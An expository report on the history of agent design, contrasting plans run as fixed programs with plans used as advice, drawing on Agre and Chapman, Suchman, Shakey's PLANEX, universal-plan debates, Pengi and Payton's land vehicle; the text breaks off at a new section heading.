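# Plans as fixed programs and plans as advice in agent design

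## Two ways an agent can use a plan

A plan is a description, worked out beforehand, of what to do to reach a goal. Anyone who builds a robot or software agent has to choose between two broad ways for it to use a plan. The agent can carry out the plan step by step, as a computer runs a program, or it can consult the plan, along with whatever else it knows, each time it decides what to do next.

Suppose two cooks use a recipe with the instruction "Fry the onions for eight minutes, then add half a litre of stock and a teaspoon of salt." The first lets the recipe determine every action, setting a timer and adding the stock when it rings, whatever the onions look like. The second also uses the recipe but decides some actions for herself. She adds the stock after five minutes because the onions are already brown, and she leaves out the salt because she has tasted the stock.

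On a stove like the recipe writer's, both cooks make much the same dinner, and the first does less work. On a hotter stove, he burns the onions. An easily overlooked advantage of his approach is that anyone who has read the recipe knows what he will do next.

### The basic terms

An *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. One example is a hospital robot that carries blood samples from a ward to the laboratory. Its *plan* for one trip might be to leave the ward, take the east corridor, pass the fire door, and stop at the laboratory hatch. The *executive* is the part of the agent that turns a plan into actions. In the robot, it is the software that reads the step "take the east corridor" and drives the wheels to carry it out.

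A *policy* covers more situations than a plan. It is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every situation the agent can meet, so the robot's policy has an entry for a flat battery even if the battery never runs flat.

*Value* is the total future reward an agent can expect from a situation, or from taking a certain action in it. Reward is a score the designer assigns to what happens. If a delivery earns 10 points and each minute on the way subtracts 1, the value for a robot with a clear four-minute path to the hatch is 6. Some designers instead use the *cost-to-go*, the least total cost of reaching the goal from a given situation, which here is four minutes.

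*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error, using the reward it collects. After hundreds of trips, a robot that learns this way may start to avoid the east corridor during visiting hours, even though nobody gave it a rule about visitors.

### Program or advice

Agre and Chapman (1988) gave the distinction between the two uses of a plan its standard form in *What are plans for?*, a memo from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that appeared in print in 1990. They called the two uses plan-as-program and plan-as-communication. *Plan as advice* is a plainer name for the second.

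When a plan works as a program, the executive follows it mechanically. In Agre and Chapman's summary, "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb." The executive performs the basic actions in the order given and watches only for conditions the planner specified. It has no information about kitchens or hospitals beyond what the plan contains, and it never swaps, reorders or fills in a step. If something goes wrong, it stops and returns control to the planner.

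Under the second view, the agent keeps redeciding what to do, and the plan is one of several resources it can use. Agre and Chapman treat a plan as the same kind of resource as the layout of your equipment or a string tied round your finger. The plan's user has to work out what its words refer to in the current situation, which can take a lot of thought, so this view moves much of the intelligence from the planner to the user. It also lowers the standard for a plan, because advice is good enough if a sensible agent can find some way to act on it, while a program must spell out everything its executive will need.

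The two kinds of agent often take the same actions for different reasons. Agre and Chapman give an example from Pengo, an arcade game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. In one position no cube is in line with the bee, so the penguin must first kick a cube sideways until it stops against another, then walk round and kick it at the bee. A planner would write this down as four steps, and its executive would make the last kick because its step counter had reached four. Pengi, Agre and Chapman's program for playing the game, makes the same kick because it detects that the bee is now in line. If the bee moved out of line after step three, Pengi would not make the kick, but the executive still would unless someone had added a check.

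Pengi did not use a plan, even as advice. Its designers used it to show that an agent can act sensibly towards a goal without one, though they thought a harder game might force it to consult a plan occasionally. They also proposed that using your own plan is much like using somebody else's. If they are right, the same design questions arise whether an agent wrote its plan itself or got it from a person.

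Agre and Chapman favoured treating plans as advice. They raised four objections to treating plans as fixed programs, ranging from the amount of computation that complete plans require to the difficulty of matching a plan's symbols to real objects. They were more cautious about plans as advice. Most of their evidence for this view came from watching people, and they said they did not know whether the answers had to be the same for robots.

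### Where "execution" came from

The word "executing", as applied to a plan, carries a theory, though engineers use it so routinely that this is easy to miss. Agre and Chapman traced the theory to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram.

Some psychologists of the time believed that animals carry a mental map of their world. *Images and Plans*, the book's first chapter, repeats Edwin Guthrie's taunt that a theory which gives a rat only a map leaves it "buried in thought". Knowing where the food is does not make the rat move. Miller and his colleagues turned to the plan to connect knowledge with action.

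In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), Miller, Galanter and Pribram meant something less tidy by "Plan" than the word's later use suggests. *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre's 1988 doctoral thesis, collects their definitions. They defined a Plan, with a capital letter, as any hierarchical process in an organism that can control the order of its operations. They were reasonably confident that a Plan is "essentially the same as a program for a computer", and they held that a creature executes a Plan when that Plan is controlling what it does. Yet within a page they also used the word for a rough sketch with only the main headings filled in. Their opening chapter is even looser, with an example in which someone brushing their teeth decides to answer a pile of letters after lunch, without listing the names or drafting a line, and leaves the details until then.

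Both views of plans already appear in the 1960 book. Agre called this a "profound ambiguity" in his part of the panel discussion *Execution-time Response* (Hammond, Agre and colleagues, 1990). If agents take whole plans from a library and run them, that explains why their behaviour has structure, but it makes them almost completely inflexible. Assembling plans as they go would explain their flexibility but not the structure of their behaviour. The book needed both explanations.

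Agre and Chapman suspected that the word "execution" helped lead researchers to build something like a program interpreter, because executing an order means carrying it out to the letter. Their memo offers no real test of this guess about the field's history. Researchers may also have chosen this design because programming languages were the tool they understood best.

### Suchman and the photocopier

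The idea of a plan as a resource owes most to Lucy Suchman's study of people making copies. Suchman, an anthropologist, joined Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto as an intern in 1979 to write her thesis, as Szymanski and Whalen recount in *Making Work Visible*. The thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), became a book in 1987.

Her subject was a large photocopier with an attached computer that taught newcomers how to use it. Users first answered questions about their originals and the copies they wanted. The system used the answers to fill in a job description, chose a plan based on that description, and showed the plan on a screen one instruction at a time. It had no view of the user, but it could detect when someone opened a cover, put paper in a tray or picked an item on the screen. It matched each event to a place in its plan to find the next instruction. The designers assumed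 that a person who was following the instructions was following the plan.

Suchman found that the plan directly determined what the machine did, while the user had to discover the plan by working out what each instruction meant for the actual object in front of them. The same plan was a program for the copier and advice for the user. She called the machine's insensitivity to circumstances "a central design resource, and a fundamental limitation". Ignoring nearly everything about the user made the system possible to build. Years later, in an interview that Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* quotes, she said that the system had so little access to what people were doing that it could not follow them just by assuming that they were carrying out a plan.

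Suchman compared a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the ground because the traveller will be able to see it, and a plan can be short for the same reason. The book also uses the example of a canoe about to go through rapids. According to the passage quoted in *Lessons from Lucy Suchman*, the plan puts the paddler in the best position to use their skills, and those skills, rather than the plan, get the canoe through.

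She concluded in her book that it is wrong to imagine plans as controlling actions, just as it would be absurd to think that a map controls a traveller (quoted in Svein 2023, *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*, a University of Oslo teaching note). That may well be true of people, but it is plainly false of the copier in her own study, which engineers had built to be controlled by its plan. A designer therefore has to decide what plans should do.

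### Replanning, commitment and the ground between

Few working systems sit at either extreme. *Replanning*, which is close to the program end, means making a new plan, or a new remainder of the old one, while the agent is already acting. The executive runs the plan until trouble stops it, and the planner then makes another. Agre and Chapman scorned this approach, comparing it to waiting for your car to hit something before changing direction. This kind of replanner also misses lucky chances, because it makes a new plan only after something goes wrong.

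Other designs leave more decisions until the agent carries out the plan. In James Firby's system, which he describes in the panel by Hammond and colleagues, a plan lists tasks but leaves the actions open. Each task comes with a test for whether it is done, a period during which it matters, and several methods for different circumstances. The executive picks a method when it reaches the task. In the same panel, Richard Alterman describes a planner that starts from an old routine and adapts it to the new situation, as someone who knows the San Francisco area's trains might do when first riding the New York subway.

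From the advice end, the middle ground looks like *commitment*, which means holding to a plan without reopening the decision at every step. Reopening it is called *reconsideration*. The philosopher Michael Bratman made commitment central to his account of intention, and it appeals to engineers partly because looking and thinking take time. Suppose the hospital robot can usually get through the east corridor in 4 minutes, but on one trip in five it finds the fire door shut and has to replan and go back round, so the whole trip takes 12 minutes. The west corridor always takes 6.

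| What the robot does | Door open | Door shut | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes west | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Goes east, replans if the door stops it | 4 | 12 | 5.6 |
| Looks at the door first, at no cost, then chooses | 4 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Looks first, and the look takes 1.5 minutes | 5.5 | 7.5 | 5.9 |

A look that takes no time saves 1.2 minutes a trip. If looking takes longer than that, the robot does better to commit to the east corridor without checking. Reid Simmons, another member of the panel in Hammond and colleagues, similarly says that how often a robot with few sensors checks a condition should depend on how likely the condition is to occur, how urgent the response is and how long the robot needs to react. Agre thought that redeciding takes less work than it seems to. Daily life is mostly routine, so an agent's reasons for acting change little from one moment to the next,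 and an agent that keeps a record of its reasons only has to update what has changed.

In one respect, the example overstates the advantage of the robot that looks. A planner who knew about the door could have written the check into the plan as a branch, and a simple executive would then have taken the same 4.4 minutes. Redeciding is more useful for conditions nobody anticipated, such as a wet floor, but the table can't fairly include that benefit.

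Two settings determine where an agent falls between treating a plan as a fixed program and treating it as advice. The first is how often it reconsiders its decision. The second is its *deference*, the weight it gives to an outside plan, order or piece of advice relative to its own judgement. A robot that reconsiders every second but nearly always follows the plan will behave much like one running a fixed program.

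### Predicting, limiting and redirecting an agent

*Controllability* is how well people can predict, limit and redirect what an agent does. These are three separate properties, and a robot that runs its plan as a program does not necessarily have more of all three.

An agent that runs its plan as a program is easier to predict than one that treats the plan as advice. Suchman opens her thesis with two navigators. The European charts a course and steers by it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and responds to wind, waves and stars as they come; he can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Someone waiting at a particular spot along the route would prefer the European, whose course is known in advance. Similarly, a supervisor knows that the robot that runs its plan as a program will always set off down the east corridor, but knows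 only that the robot that looks first goes east on about four trips in five.

When an agent runs its plan as a program, a designer can prevent an action by leaving it out of the plan, although a replanner may put it into the next version. An agent that treats its plan as advice weighs a prohibition against other considerations. Among the arcade players whom Agre and Chapman filmed, one such prohibition lapsed without anybody withdrawing it. A designer who needs a firm limit on an agent that uses plans as advice has to put it outside the agent's judgement, for instance with a locked door or a speed governor on the motor.

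The ranking reverses when someone needs to redirect the agent. Suppose the robot is halfway down the corridor when a nurse asks for the samples to go to the operating theatre instead. An agent that decides again at every step can take her request into account at the next one. A simple executive can do so only if the planner provided for it. Otherwise, she must stop the robot and wait for a new plan, much as the European navigator has to alter his chart before he can respond to the unexpected. But if the advice-taking robot gives too much weight to its original orders or its own judgement, it still won't do what she asks, and she is no better off than with the executive.

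A design can therefore do well in one of these respects and badly in another. The program robot is easy to predict and limit but hard to redirect. If locked doors confine the advice-taking robot, it is well limited and easy to redirect, but its route is still hard to predict. Knowing an agent's steps is also different from knowing where it will end up. The program robot's supervisor knows which corridor it will take but can't be sure the samples will arrive, because a shut fire door stops the robot on one trip in five.

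## Running a plan as a program

A robot that runs its plan as a program usually works in a *sense-plan-act* cycle. It reads its sensors and updates a world model, a stored description of its surroundings. A planner then searches for a series of actions that would reach the goal if the model were correct. The executive performs those actions, and the cycle repeats.

In the simplest version, the executive checks nothing until it has finished. That works only if the model is right and stays right. In *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, Munson (1971) argued that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must monitor whether its plan is succeeding. The designer then has to decide what to monitor, since every check takes time.

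### PLANEX and the triangle table

An early answer came from the Stanford Research Institute's robot Shakey, a battery-powered vehicle with a television camera and a bar for pushing boxes. Shakey's planner was STRIPS, and its executive was PLANEX. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) introduced PLANEX, and *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) extended it.

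STRIPS stored its world model as logical statements, such as "box A is in room 2". It described each action by its preconditions (the statements that must be true beforehand) and by the statements the action adds to the model and deletes from it. To make a plan, STRIPS had to prove each action's preconditions and then the goal. PLANEX recorded these proofs because they show what each step depends on.

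Suppose the robot is in room 1 and has to push box A against box B in room 2. Its plan has three steps: go to the door, pass through it, and push the box. (Shakey needed a separate action to drive up to a box, which this example treats as part of the push.) A *triangle table* shows what each step needs and where it comes from:

| Needed for | True at the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 | Added by step 3 |
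|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: go to the door | robot in room 1 | | | |
| Step 2: pass through | robot in room 1, door open | robot at door | | |
| Step 3: push A to B | A in room 2, B in room 2 | | robot in room 2 | |
| The goal | | | | A next to B |

From this table, PLANEX can find the conditions for running the rest of the plan from any step onwards. Fikes called each such set of conditions a *kernel*. For a plan of *n* steps, let P(*i*) be the statements that prove step *i*'s preconditions and A(*i*) the statements that step *i* adds. The last kernel, K(*n*+1), contains the statements that prove the goal. The earlier ones follow by working backwards:

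K(*i*) = P(*i*) ∪ (K(*i*+1) − A(*i*))

In other words, the robot can start at step *i* if that step's own preconditions hold and so does everything the later steps need, apart from what step *i* will itself supply. The example has four kernels:

- K(4): A is next to B.
- K(3): the robot, A and B are all in room 2.
- K(2): the robot is in room 1 and at the door, the door is open, and A and B are in room 2.
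- K(1): the same as K(2), except that the robot need not be at the door.

Before every action, PLANEX tests the kernels in order from the goal backwards and stops at the first one that is true. If that is the goal kernel, the job is done. Otherwise, PLANEX runs the corresponding step and starts testing again. If no kernel is true, it calls the planner.

When all goes well, K(1) is true at the start, and each step makes the next kernel true. PLANEX runs steps 1, 2 and 3, finds that K(4) is true, and stops.

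If someone carries the robot into room 2 before it reaches the door, K(3) is true, so PLANEX skips the first two steps and pushes the box. If someone has also pushed the boxes together, and the model includes that fact, K(4) is true and the robot has nothing left to do.

A person might instead undo a step by wheeling the robot back to the middle of room 1 after it has passed through the door. K(3) is then false, and K(2) is also false because the robot isn't at the door. K(1) is true, so PLANEX repeats the first two steps.

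Finally, suppose the door shuts while the robot is still in room 1. None of the kernels holds, so PLANEX calls STRIPS with each kernel as a possible goal. If there is a way round through room 3, STRIPS can plan a route that makes K(3) true, and PLANEX then returns to the original plan and pushes the box. STRIPS only has to get the robot back to some point in the original plan, which often takes one or two steps.

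Fikes traced a longer scenario, anticipated rather than recorded from a run, in which all of this happens. A robot has to gather three boxes, but its model puts one of them in the wrong place. It bumps into an unknown box, repeats the failed movement, discovers that two boxes are already together, and skips the step that would have pushed them. It then meets a closed door and plans a way round. Fikes and colleagues later reported a run with the real robot, in which Shakey found a box blocking a door and reached the target room through another door. PLANEX managed this without calling the planner because by 1972 it used generalised plans, in which variables replaced particular rooms and doors, so it could try the same plan with a different room.

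PLANEX, one of the earliest programs for executing plans, could already skip steps, repeat them and, within limits, change what they applied to. It had no step counter like the one in Agre and Chapman's Pengo example. If a planner had proved that the last kick would work because the bee was in line with the cube, PLANEX would have checked that they were in line before kicking.

Fikes claimed only that the rest of the plan will succeed if a kernel is true in the robot's actual surroundings and every action has the effects in its description. But PLANEX tests kernels against the robot's model of its surroundings. If someone moves box A out of room 2 while the robot is in room 1, the model still puts the box in room 2, and the robot sets off to push a box that is no longer there.

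The execution rule also did not limit the number of attempts. When an action fails without changing any statement in the table, the same kernel stays true and PLANEX runs the same action again. In Fikes's scenario, the second attempt gets further because the movement routine has added the obstacle to the model, but a robot with a slipping wheel could keep trying until its battery ran out.

### Four objections to plans as programs

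Agre and Chapman objected that a complete plan takes too much computation to make, is upset by unpredictable events, needs too much detail, and uses symbols that are hard to connect to real objects. PLANEX and later replanners address some of these objections much better than others.

**Too much computation.** Agre and Chapman cited Chapman's proofs that some forms of planning are intractable and argued that the problem gets worse as descriptions of actions become more realistic. PLANEX does not make the original plan easier to find. STRIPS took about 3 to 14 minutes on each of the four test tasks it could solve from scratch, none of which was longer than a few steps. Fikes and colleagues dismissed making a new plan after every action as obviously taking too much computation.

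PLANEX reduced how often the robot had to plan, and its kernels gave the planner easier targets. Reusing parts of old plans cut the time for one task from 14 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 37 seconds, and let STRIPS solve an 11-step task that it could not otherwise solve. Today's computers would solve these problems quickly, but a faster computer does not remove the worst cases. The objection therefore has little force against a robot choosing between two corridors, but a great deal against one that must coordinate hundreds of interacting jobs.

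Unpredictable events are the problem PLANEX handles best, as long as they change a statement in the triangle table. Agre and Chapman distinguished contingencies, which get in the way of a plan, from opportunities, which offer a better way to reach the goal. If you are going to the kitchen for a pen, a closed kitchen door is a contingency, while a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen is an opportunity. PLANEX would detect the closed door because the plan requires an open one, but it would miss some contingencies that violate no precondition. For example, if you are already wearing shoes, you can still put your trousers on, though it is usually better to take the shoes off first.

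Opportunities are harder to detect because they don't make anything in the plan fail. The route to the kitchen is still clear and every other condition for continuing holds, so the robot walks past the pen on the desk. The plan lists the conditions for carrying it out, but not everything that would make a better plan possible.

The three-step plan above mentions 7 distinct statements, and an executive can easily test all of them. Looking for shortcuts takes many more checks. The model of Shakey's seven-room test area had about 160 statements, and any of them might reveal a shortcut. So might any of the 160 × 159 / 2 = 12,720 pairs, such as an open door and a box just beyond it. To find out whether a pair helps, the agent has to work out what it could do with both facts, which is planning again.

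PLANEX can take advantage of an opportunity that completes a step in its plan. Fikes and colleagues imagined a robot that plans to push a box under a window, climb on it and close the window, but finds another box already there. With a generalised plan, PLANEX can use that box and skip the push. It couldn't use a window-closing pole left against the wall, because no step in the plan involves a pole.

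A replanner that acts only after a failure also misses opportunities. Making a new plan after every step would reveal opportunities that the sensors had added to the model, but it would require much more planning. The roboticist David Payton instead gave his vehicle a plan that it could consult from wherever it was.

STRIPS did not try to specify a robot's activity completely, which Agre and Chapman argued no planner could do because real activity is too complicated. A step such as "go to box A" called a routine that chose a route, drove the robot along it, and took a picture if the robot hit something. The planner needed only a description of what the routine required and what it should achieve.

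Sacerdoti's NOAH system, described in *A Structure For Plans and Behavior* (1975), began with a one-step plan, "solve the given goal", and expanded it through several levels of detail. If something unexpected happened, or a person following the plan needed more explanation, NOAH could resume planning from that point.

Agre and Chapman doubted that this would be enough. Each routine must do what the planner expects whenever the planner might use it, and such routines are hard to write. In a hospital corridor, "go to the hatch" may be reliable enough to treat as a single step. In a crowded ward, whether the robot can get past a bed may depend on who is in it and what the nurses are doing, so the planner cannot safely leave all of that to a movement routine. Replanning lets a designer postpone some details, but the designer still has to write reliable routines.

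**Connecting symbols to objects.** A plan that refers to box A is useful only if the robot can tell which box that is. In Fikes's scenario, the robot hits a box on its way to a target box and adds it to the model as a new object. The box it hit might equally be the target, in an unexpected place. PLANEX cannot tell which is true, because its tests begin only after something else has turned the camera picture into statements about named boxes.

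Later work on replanning left the same gap. Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, described a system that could monitor and revise its plans, but he assumed that new information would arrive already in logical form. If the system has identified the wrong box, a new plan is no better than the old one. Agre and Chapman's own example suggests putting a bar code on every object, which works for blood samples and warehouse shelves but helps less when a plan refers to "the patient who looks unwell".

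### An answer for every situation

Another way to avoid calling the planner during execution is to decide in advance what the agent should do in every situation. A plan that does this is a policy, in the terms of the previous section. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) calls it a *universal plan* and proposes a method for building one automatically. The designer gives the planner a goal but no starting point. The planner works out reactions for the situations it anticipates, and the robot's surroundings determine which reactions the robot uses.

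A universal plan for the box-pushing robot would include what to do when the door is shut, so the robot would no longer need to call the planner in that case. However, Ginsberg (1989) argued in *Universal Planning* that the table of situations and actions must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, so its size is a drawback even if the time needed to compile it is ignored. An agent therefore has to do some thinking between observing and acting.

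The argument is based on counting the possible plans. An agent with *n* yes-or-no sensors can face 2ⁿ different readings. If it has four possible actions, there are 4 to the power 2ⁿ different universal plans. Telling them apart takes 2 × 2ⁿ bits, so most of them need about that much storage, however they are compressed. That is 2,048 bits for 10 sensors, about 268 megabytes for 30, and about 281 terabytes for 50.

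Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg's argument holds for arbitrary plans, but useful plans are not arbitrary. By the same argument, computers couldn't process images or business records, since an arbitrary function of a million pixels needs an impossibly large circuit. Vision is feasible because images have structure, and Chapman expected the same of action. He also pointed out that Pengi's visual system had a small memory, so the program could respond differently to identical sensor readings. Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan allowed no memory.

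Chapman wrote a demonstration program called Blockhead in a day. Ginsberg had used stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" as an example, and Blockhead solved a more general version, copying any stack it was shown. With 45 blocks there are 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, arrangements. Blockhead handled all of them with a circuit of 152 logic gates and a visual system that could keep track of a few marked places.

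The system worked from the bottom of the stack. It marked a block to copy, searched for another with the same letter, and moved whatever was on top of that block to the table. Then it put the matching block in place and moved its marker up one block. It never recorded which blocks it was clearing away, because that made no difference to what it did next. Ignoring such details reduced an enormous number of arrangements to a handful of cases.

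Blockhead shows that a small circuit with some memory can act correctly in a vast number of situations, but it is weaker evidence that such circuits are easy to find. Chapman designed this one by hand for one problem, and its visual system read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation instead of working them out from an image. Blockhead could also move every unwanted block to the table, a convenient option that many real tasks lack. Chapman was defending Pengi, not universal plans, and was unsure whether Ginsberg's criticism of Schoppers was right.

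*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) describes universal plans as a store of ready-made reactions that uses more space to save time, and rejects both extremes of that trade-off. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) likewise distinguishes plans that specify an action for every situation from those that store the results of earlier planning for only some. The second kind lets a designer store answers for common situations and leave rare ones to a planner.

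Later mathematical work supports Ginsberg's general claim. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) studied universal plans whose size and running time grow only polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They proved that such plans cannot meet even a weak standard of completeness unless the "polynomial hierarchy" collapses, which complexity theorists widely assume it does not. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* adds that the difficulty disappears if a designer drops the limit on either size or running time. The designer could then use a complete table, which is fast but huge, or a small but slow program that runs a planner every time.

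These results cover planning problems in general, so they are compatible with Chapman's point that a particular task may have a compact solution. Researchers are still looking for ways to find such solutions automatically. A recent blog post that reuses the 1972 paper's title, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, promotes a 2026 conference paper that combines two ideas from the 1972 paper: working backwards from the goal and replacing particular objects with variables. In the post, the researchers claim that policies learned this way outperform the best existing ones for planning. They are assessing their own work, but the claim fits Chapman's view that structure keeps policies small.

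### When to use a fixed program

Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, considered it acceptable for a robot to follow a plan without checking its effects if the task is simple and people have carefully engineered the surroundings. A machine that fills identical bottles behind a safety screen is a good example. Its parts arrive in known positions and nobody else moves them, so a more intelligent plan executor would add little.

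Even small error rates matter in a long plan, though. Suppose a laboratory robot has a 20-step job and each step works 95% of the time. If it can't detect or repeat failed steps, it will finish correctly on only about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰). If an executive like PLANEX can detect every failure and repeat the step once, with the same chance of success, each step works 99.75% of the time and the whole job succeeds about 95% of the time. The plan stays the same, but the robot must be able to detect the failure and repeat the step, and it can't repeat a step if it has spilled the sample. When a mistake would be irreversible, the robot needs to check the conditions before it acts, and stop if it can't confirm them.

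A fixed program also makes sense when people need to know the steps beforehand, for example to approve a robot's route or keep others out of its way. In software agents, fixing the plan can also be a security measure. In both cases, preventing unexpected actions may be worth some missed opportunities. The designer should still decide which repairs the executive may make, because skipping a step or choosing another room can make a supervisor's prediction wrong.

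Repeated attempts at the same step, with no change in the model, are an early sign that the program is failing. So are frequent calls to the planner, especially if it has to replace the whole plan each time instead of finding a short way back to the old one. If the executive keeps reporting success while people find boxes in the wrong rooms, the model no longer matches the world, and replanning from it won't help. Engineers may also keep adding special conditions after every incident, a sign that the surroundings are less predictable than they assumed.

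Missed opportunities don't appear as errors in the log. To find them, an engineer can review completed trips and work out the best route for each, using only what the sensors had detected at the time. If the robot took 12 minutes on trips where that information allowed a 6-minute route, following the plan doubled its travel time, even though every step succeeded.

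## Using a plan as advice

An agent that uses its plan as advice chooses each action itself, so it can take a shortcut that the planner never considered. It needs two abilities that a simple executive lacks: acting sensibly without a plan, and working out what the plan refers to in its current situation. People do both so easily that the work is hard to notice.

### Directions to the subway

In 1986, Agre lived about three blocks from a subway station in Boston. Agre and Chapman gave three people who didn't know the area one sentence of directions: go left out of the door and down to the end of the street, cross Essex, go left up the hill, and take the first right. All three found the station without difficulty.

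The sentence left out a great deal. Essex Street had no sign near that junction, which bothered the walkers but didn't stop them. They could tell that "the hill" was the Avenue de Lafayette because it was the only hill they could see from the corner. To reach it they had to go a little way to the right, round a fence. A car park came before the "first right", and they had to realise that neither it nor a driveway counted. Agre and Chapman also relied on them to know how to cross a road, and to ignore the directions if the street was full of slush or dangerous-looking people.

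A simple executive would have needed all of this spelled out, but the walkers could work out each step when they reached it. "The hill" would be too vague to identify a place on a map of Boston, but at that corner the walkers could tell which hill it meant.

The example covers only three people on one route, which is weak evidence, and it includes no comparison with more detailed directions. All three people presumably knew how cities work. The example shows that a plan can be very short when its user is competent, but a robot's designer still has to build in that competence.

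Agre and Chapman's other evidence came from videotapes of people playing arcade games in pairs, fighting monsters in a maze. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn left at once. Sometimes she hadn't reached the doorway yet. Sometimes a monster was waiting behind a door on the right and would have shot her in the back, so she turned right, killed it, and then went left. One player went past the turning to collect an energy pod and then came back. If there was no left turn but an obvious right one, the listener might assume that her partner had misspoken and turn right without comment.

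Both players could see the screen and knew the game, so the speaker could tell when a detour was part of doing what she had asked, and neither player treated these detours as disobedience. Someone reading only a list of moves would have counted several of these turns as errors. Anyone supervising such an agent therefore needs to know what it could see when it departed from an instruction.

Such freedom can also weaken a prohibition. In the game Gauntlet, one player pointed at the screen and told the others not to go below an imaginary line, because monsters would then stream round the end of a wall. Everyone eventually went below it, although nobody had withdrawn the instruction, because they all understood that it was time to attack those monsters. Treating the instruction as advice worked well for people who shared an understanding of the game, but it would be a poor way to keep a robot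 out of an operating theatre.

### Acting without a plan

Pengi, the program that played Pengo without a plan, illustrates the first of these abilities. It had a visual system, a simple way of moving the penguin, and a network of logic gates that chose each move.

A conventional planner might call two bees BEE-34 and BEE-35 and keep track of which was which. Pengi instead represented things by their relation to itself and to what it was doing, such as "the bee I am chasing". Different bees could fill that role at different times, so one rule covered all of them. This avoided part of the problem of connecting symbols to objects, because Pengi never had to establish which bee was BEE-34.

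Pengi could also prepare for a kick. If a cube was in line with a bee but a short distance away, the penguin walked towards the cube, since the bee might still be in line when the penguin arrived. Because Pengi looked again before each move, it could drop one pursuit when a bee wandered off and start another when a better chance appeared.

Agre and Chapman judged that Pengi played "a pretty decent game", although they had built only part of the network. Their memo gives no scores. They also admitted that Pengi regularly did silly things in situations they had not yet wired it to handle.

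### Is this still planning?

Suchman, Agre and Chapman belonged to a loose movement called *situated action*, which held that people and machines act mainly by responding to their circumstances. Some of its members also argued that such behaviour could not be explained as the processing of symbols. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) argued that it could, and that the movement had attacked a caricature of planning. They wrote that most plans are not fixed sequences but strategies that use current information to select each action.

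In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player has to move a pile of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One strategy is to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest to the target peg, and then move the others back on top of it. Moving each smaller pile is the same puzzle again, so the player keeps a list of unfinished goals. A program can follow this strategy without checking the positions of the disks, but it fails if someone moves a disk while it is running.

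In the other strategy, the player first looks for the largest disk not yet on the goal peg. If that disk can move there, the player moves it. Otherwise, the player finds the largest disk in the way, tries to move it to the third peg, and repeats the test until a move is possible. After making the move, the player looks at the whole puzzle again. This strategy needs no list of goals and can continue from any position. With three disks, both strategies take seven moves.

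Vera and Simon could write either strategy as a set of symbolic rules. They also treated Pengi as symbolic, because "the bee I am chasing" picks out something in the world and is therefore a symbol, like "she" or "that block" in English. They reported that beginners at the Tower of Hanoi often use versions of the looking strategy and move towards the planned one as they improve. This is a problem for the view that skill mostly replaces planning with improvisation.

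The sharpest disagreement was over Suchman's canoe example, in which she remarked that in the rapids "you effectively abandon the plan". Vera and Simon thought that anyone who expected to abandon the route would be foolish to attempt it. They believed that a good plan includes ways to recover when the canoe goes off course.

Suchman replied in the same issue, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). In the disputed passage, the paddler does use the plan to set up the canoe run, as Vera and Simon conceded in a footnote. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a practised recovery stroke is part of the plan or part of the paddler's skill. Clancey (1993), in a reply also called *Situated Action*, instead rejected the idea that processes in the brain resemble the symbols that people write and speak.

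Vera and Simon are persuasive on the narrower point that an agent can respond to its circumstances and still use symbols, but that does not settle how the agent uses a plan. Their "strategy" is what this report calls a policy, and a simple executive can run a policy as mechanically as a list of steps. A plan becomes advice only if the agent also considers information from outside the plan when it chooses what to do.

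They also identified a limit of Pengi. Everything that matters in Pengo is visible on the screen, and the player controls a single penguin. On the road, even a competent driver needs a plan for what is out of sight. Navlab, a driverless vehicle built at Carnegie Mellon, could use a neural network to follow a road and avoid obstacles, but the network could not decide to turn left to reach a destination. For that, the vehicle switched control to a module with a map.

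### Payton's missed waypoint

Researchers at Hughes Research Laboratories tested cross-country driving in August and December 1987 on the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a project of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. *Exploiting Map Plans as Resources for Action*, by David Payton, who worked at Hughes, described a drive on which the vehicle had to reach a destination without losing radio contact.

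A planner used a map to work out a route and reduced it to a series of waypoints. It put one waypoint, Goal 2, to one side of a rock outcrop because the map suggested that the rock would block the radio signal on the other side. Software used sensor readings to steer the vehicle round obstacles and, whenever it could, towards the current waypoint. Once the vehicle came within a set distance of a waypoint, it headed for the next. The method had worked in simulation.

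On the real drive, the vehicle reached Goal 1, but obstacles kept it from turning towards Goal 2, and it went round the wrong side of the rock. The radio unexpectedly kept working, so the vehicle could have driven straight on to Goal 3, but it kept trying to reach Goal 2.

The list of waypoints did not include the reason for Goal 2, so the steering software couldn't rule out that the waypoint marked the only gap leading to Goal 3. In that case, going back would have been right. Payton concluded that the list specified both too much and too little, because it required reaching a particular spot that didn't matter but left out the need for radio contact.

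The vehicle already used part of its plan as advice, since the steering software departed from the planned line to avoid a rock. But the vehicle followed the order of the waypoints as a fixed program, because only arrival could remove Goal 2 from the list. A designer who wants a plan to serve as advice has to check every level at which the agent uses it.

### Keeping the cost-to-go

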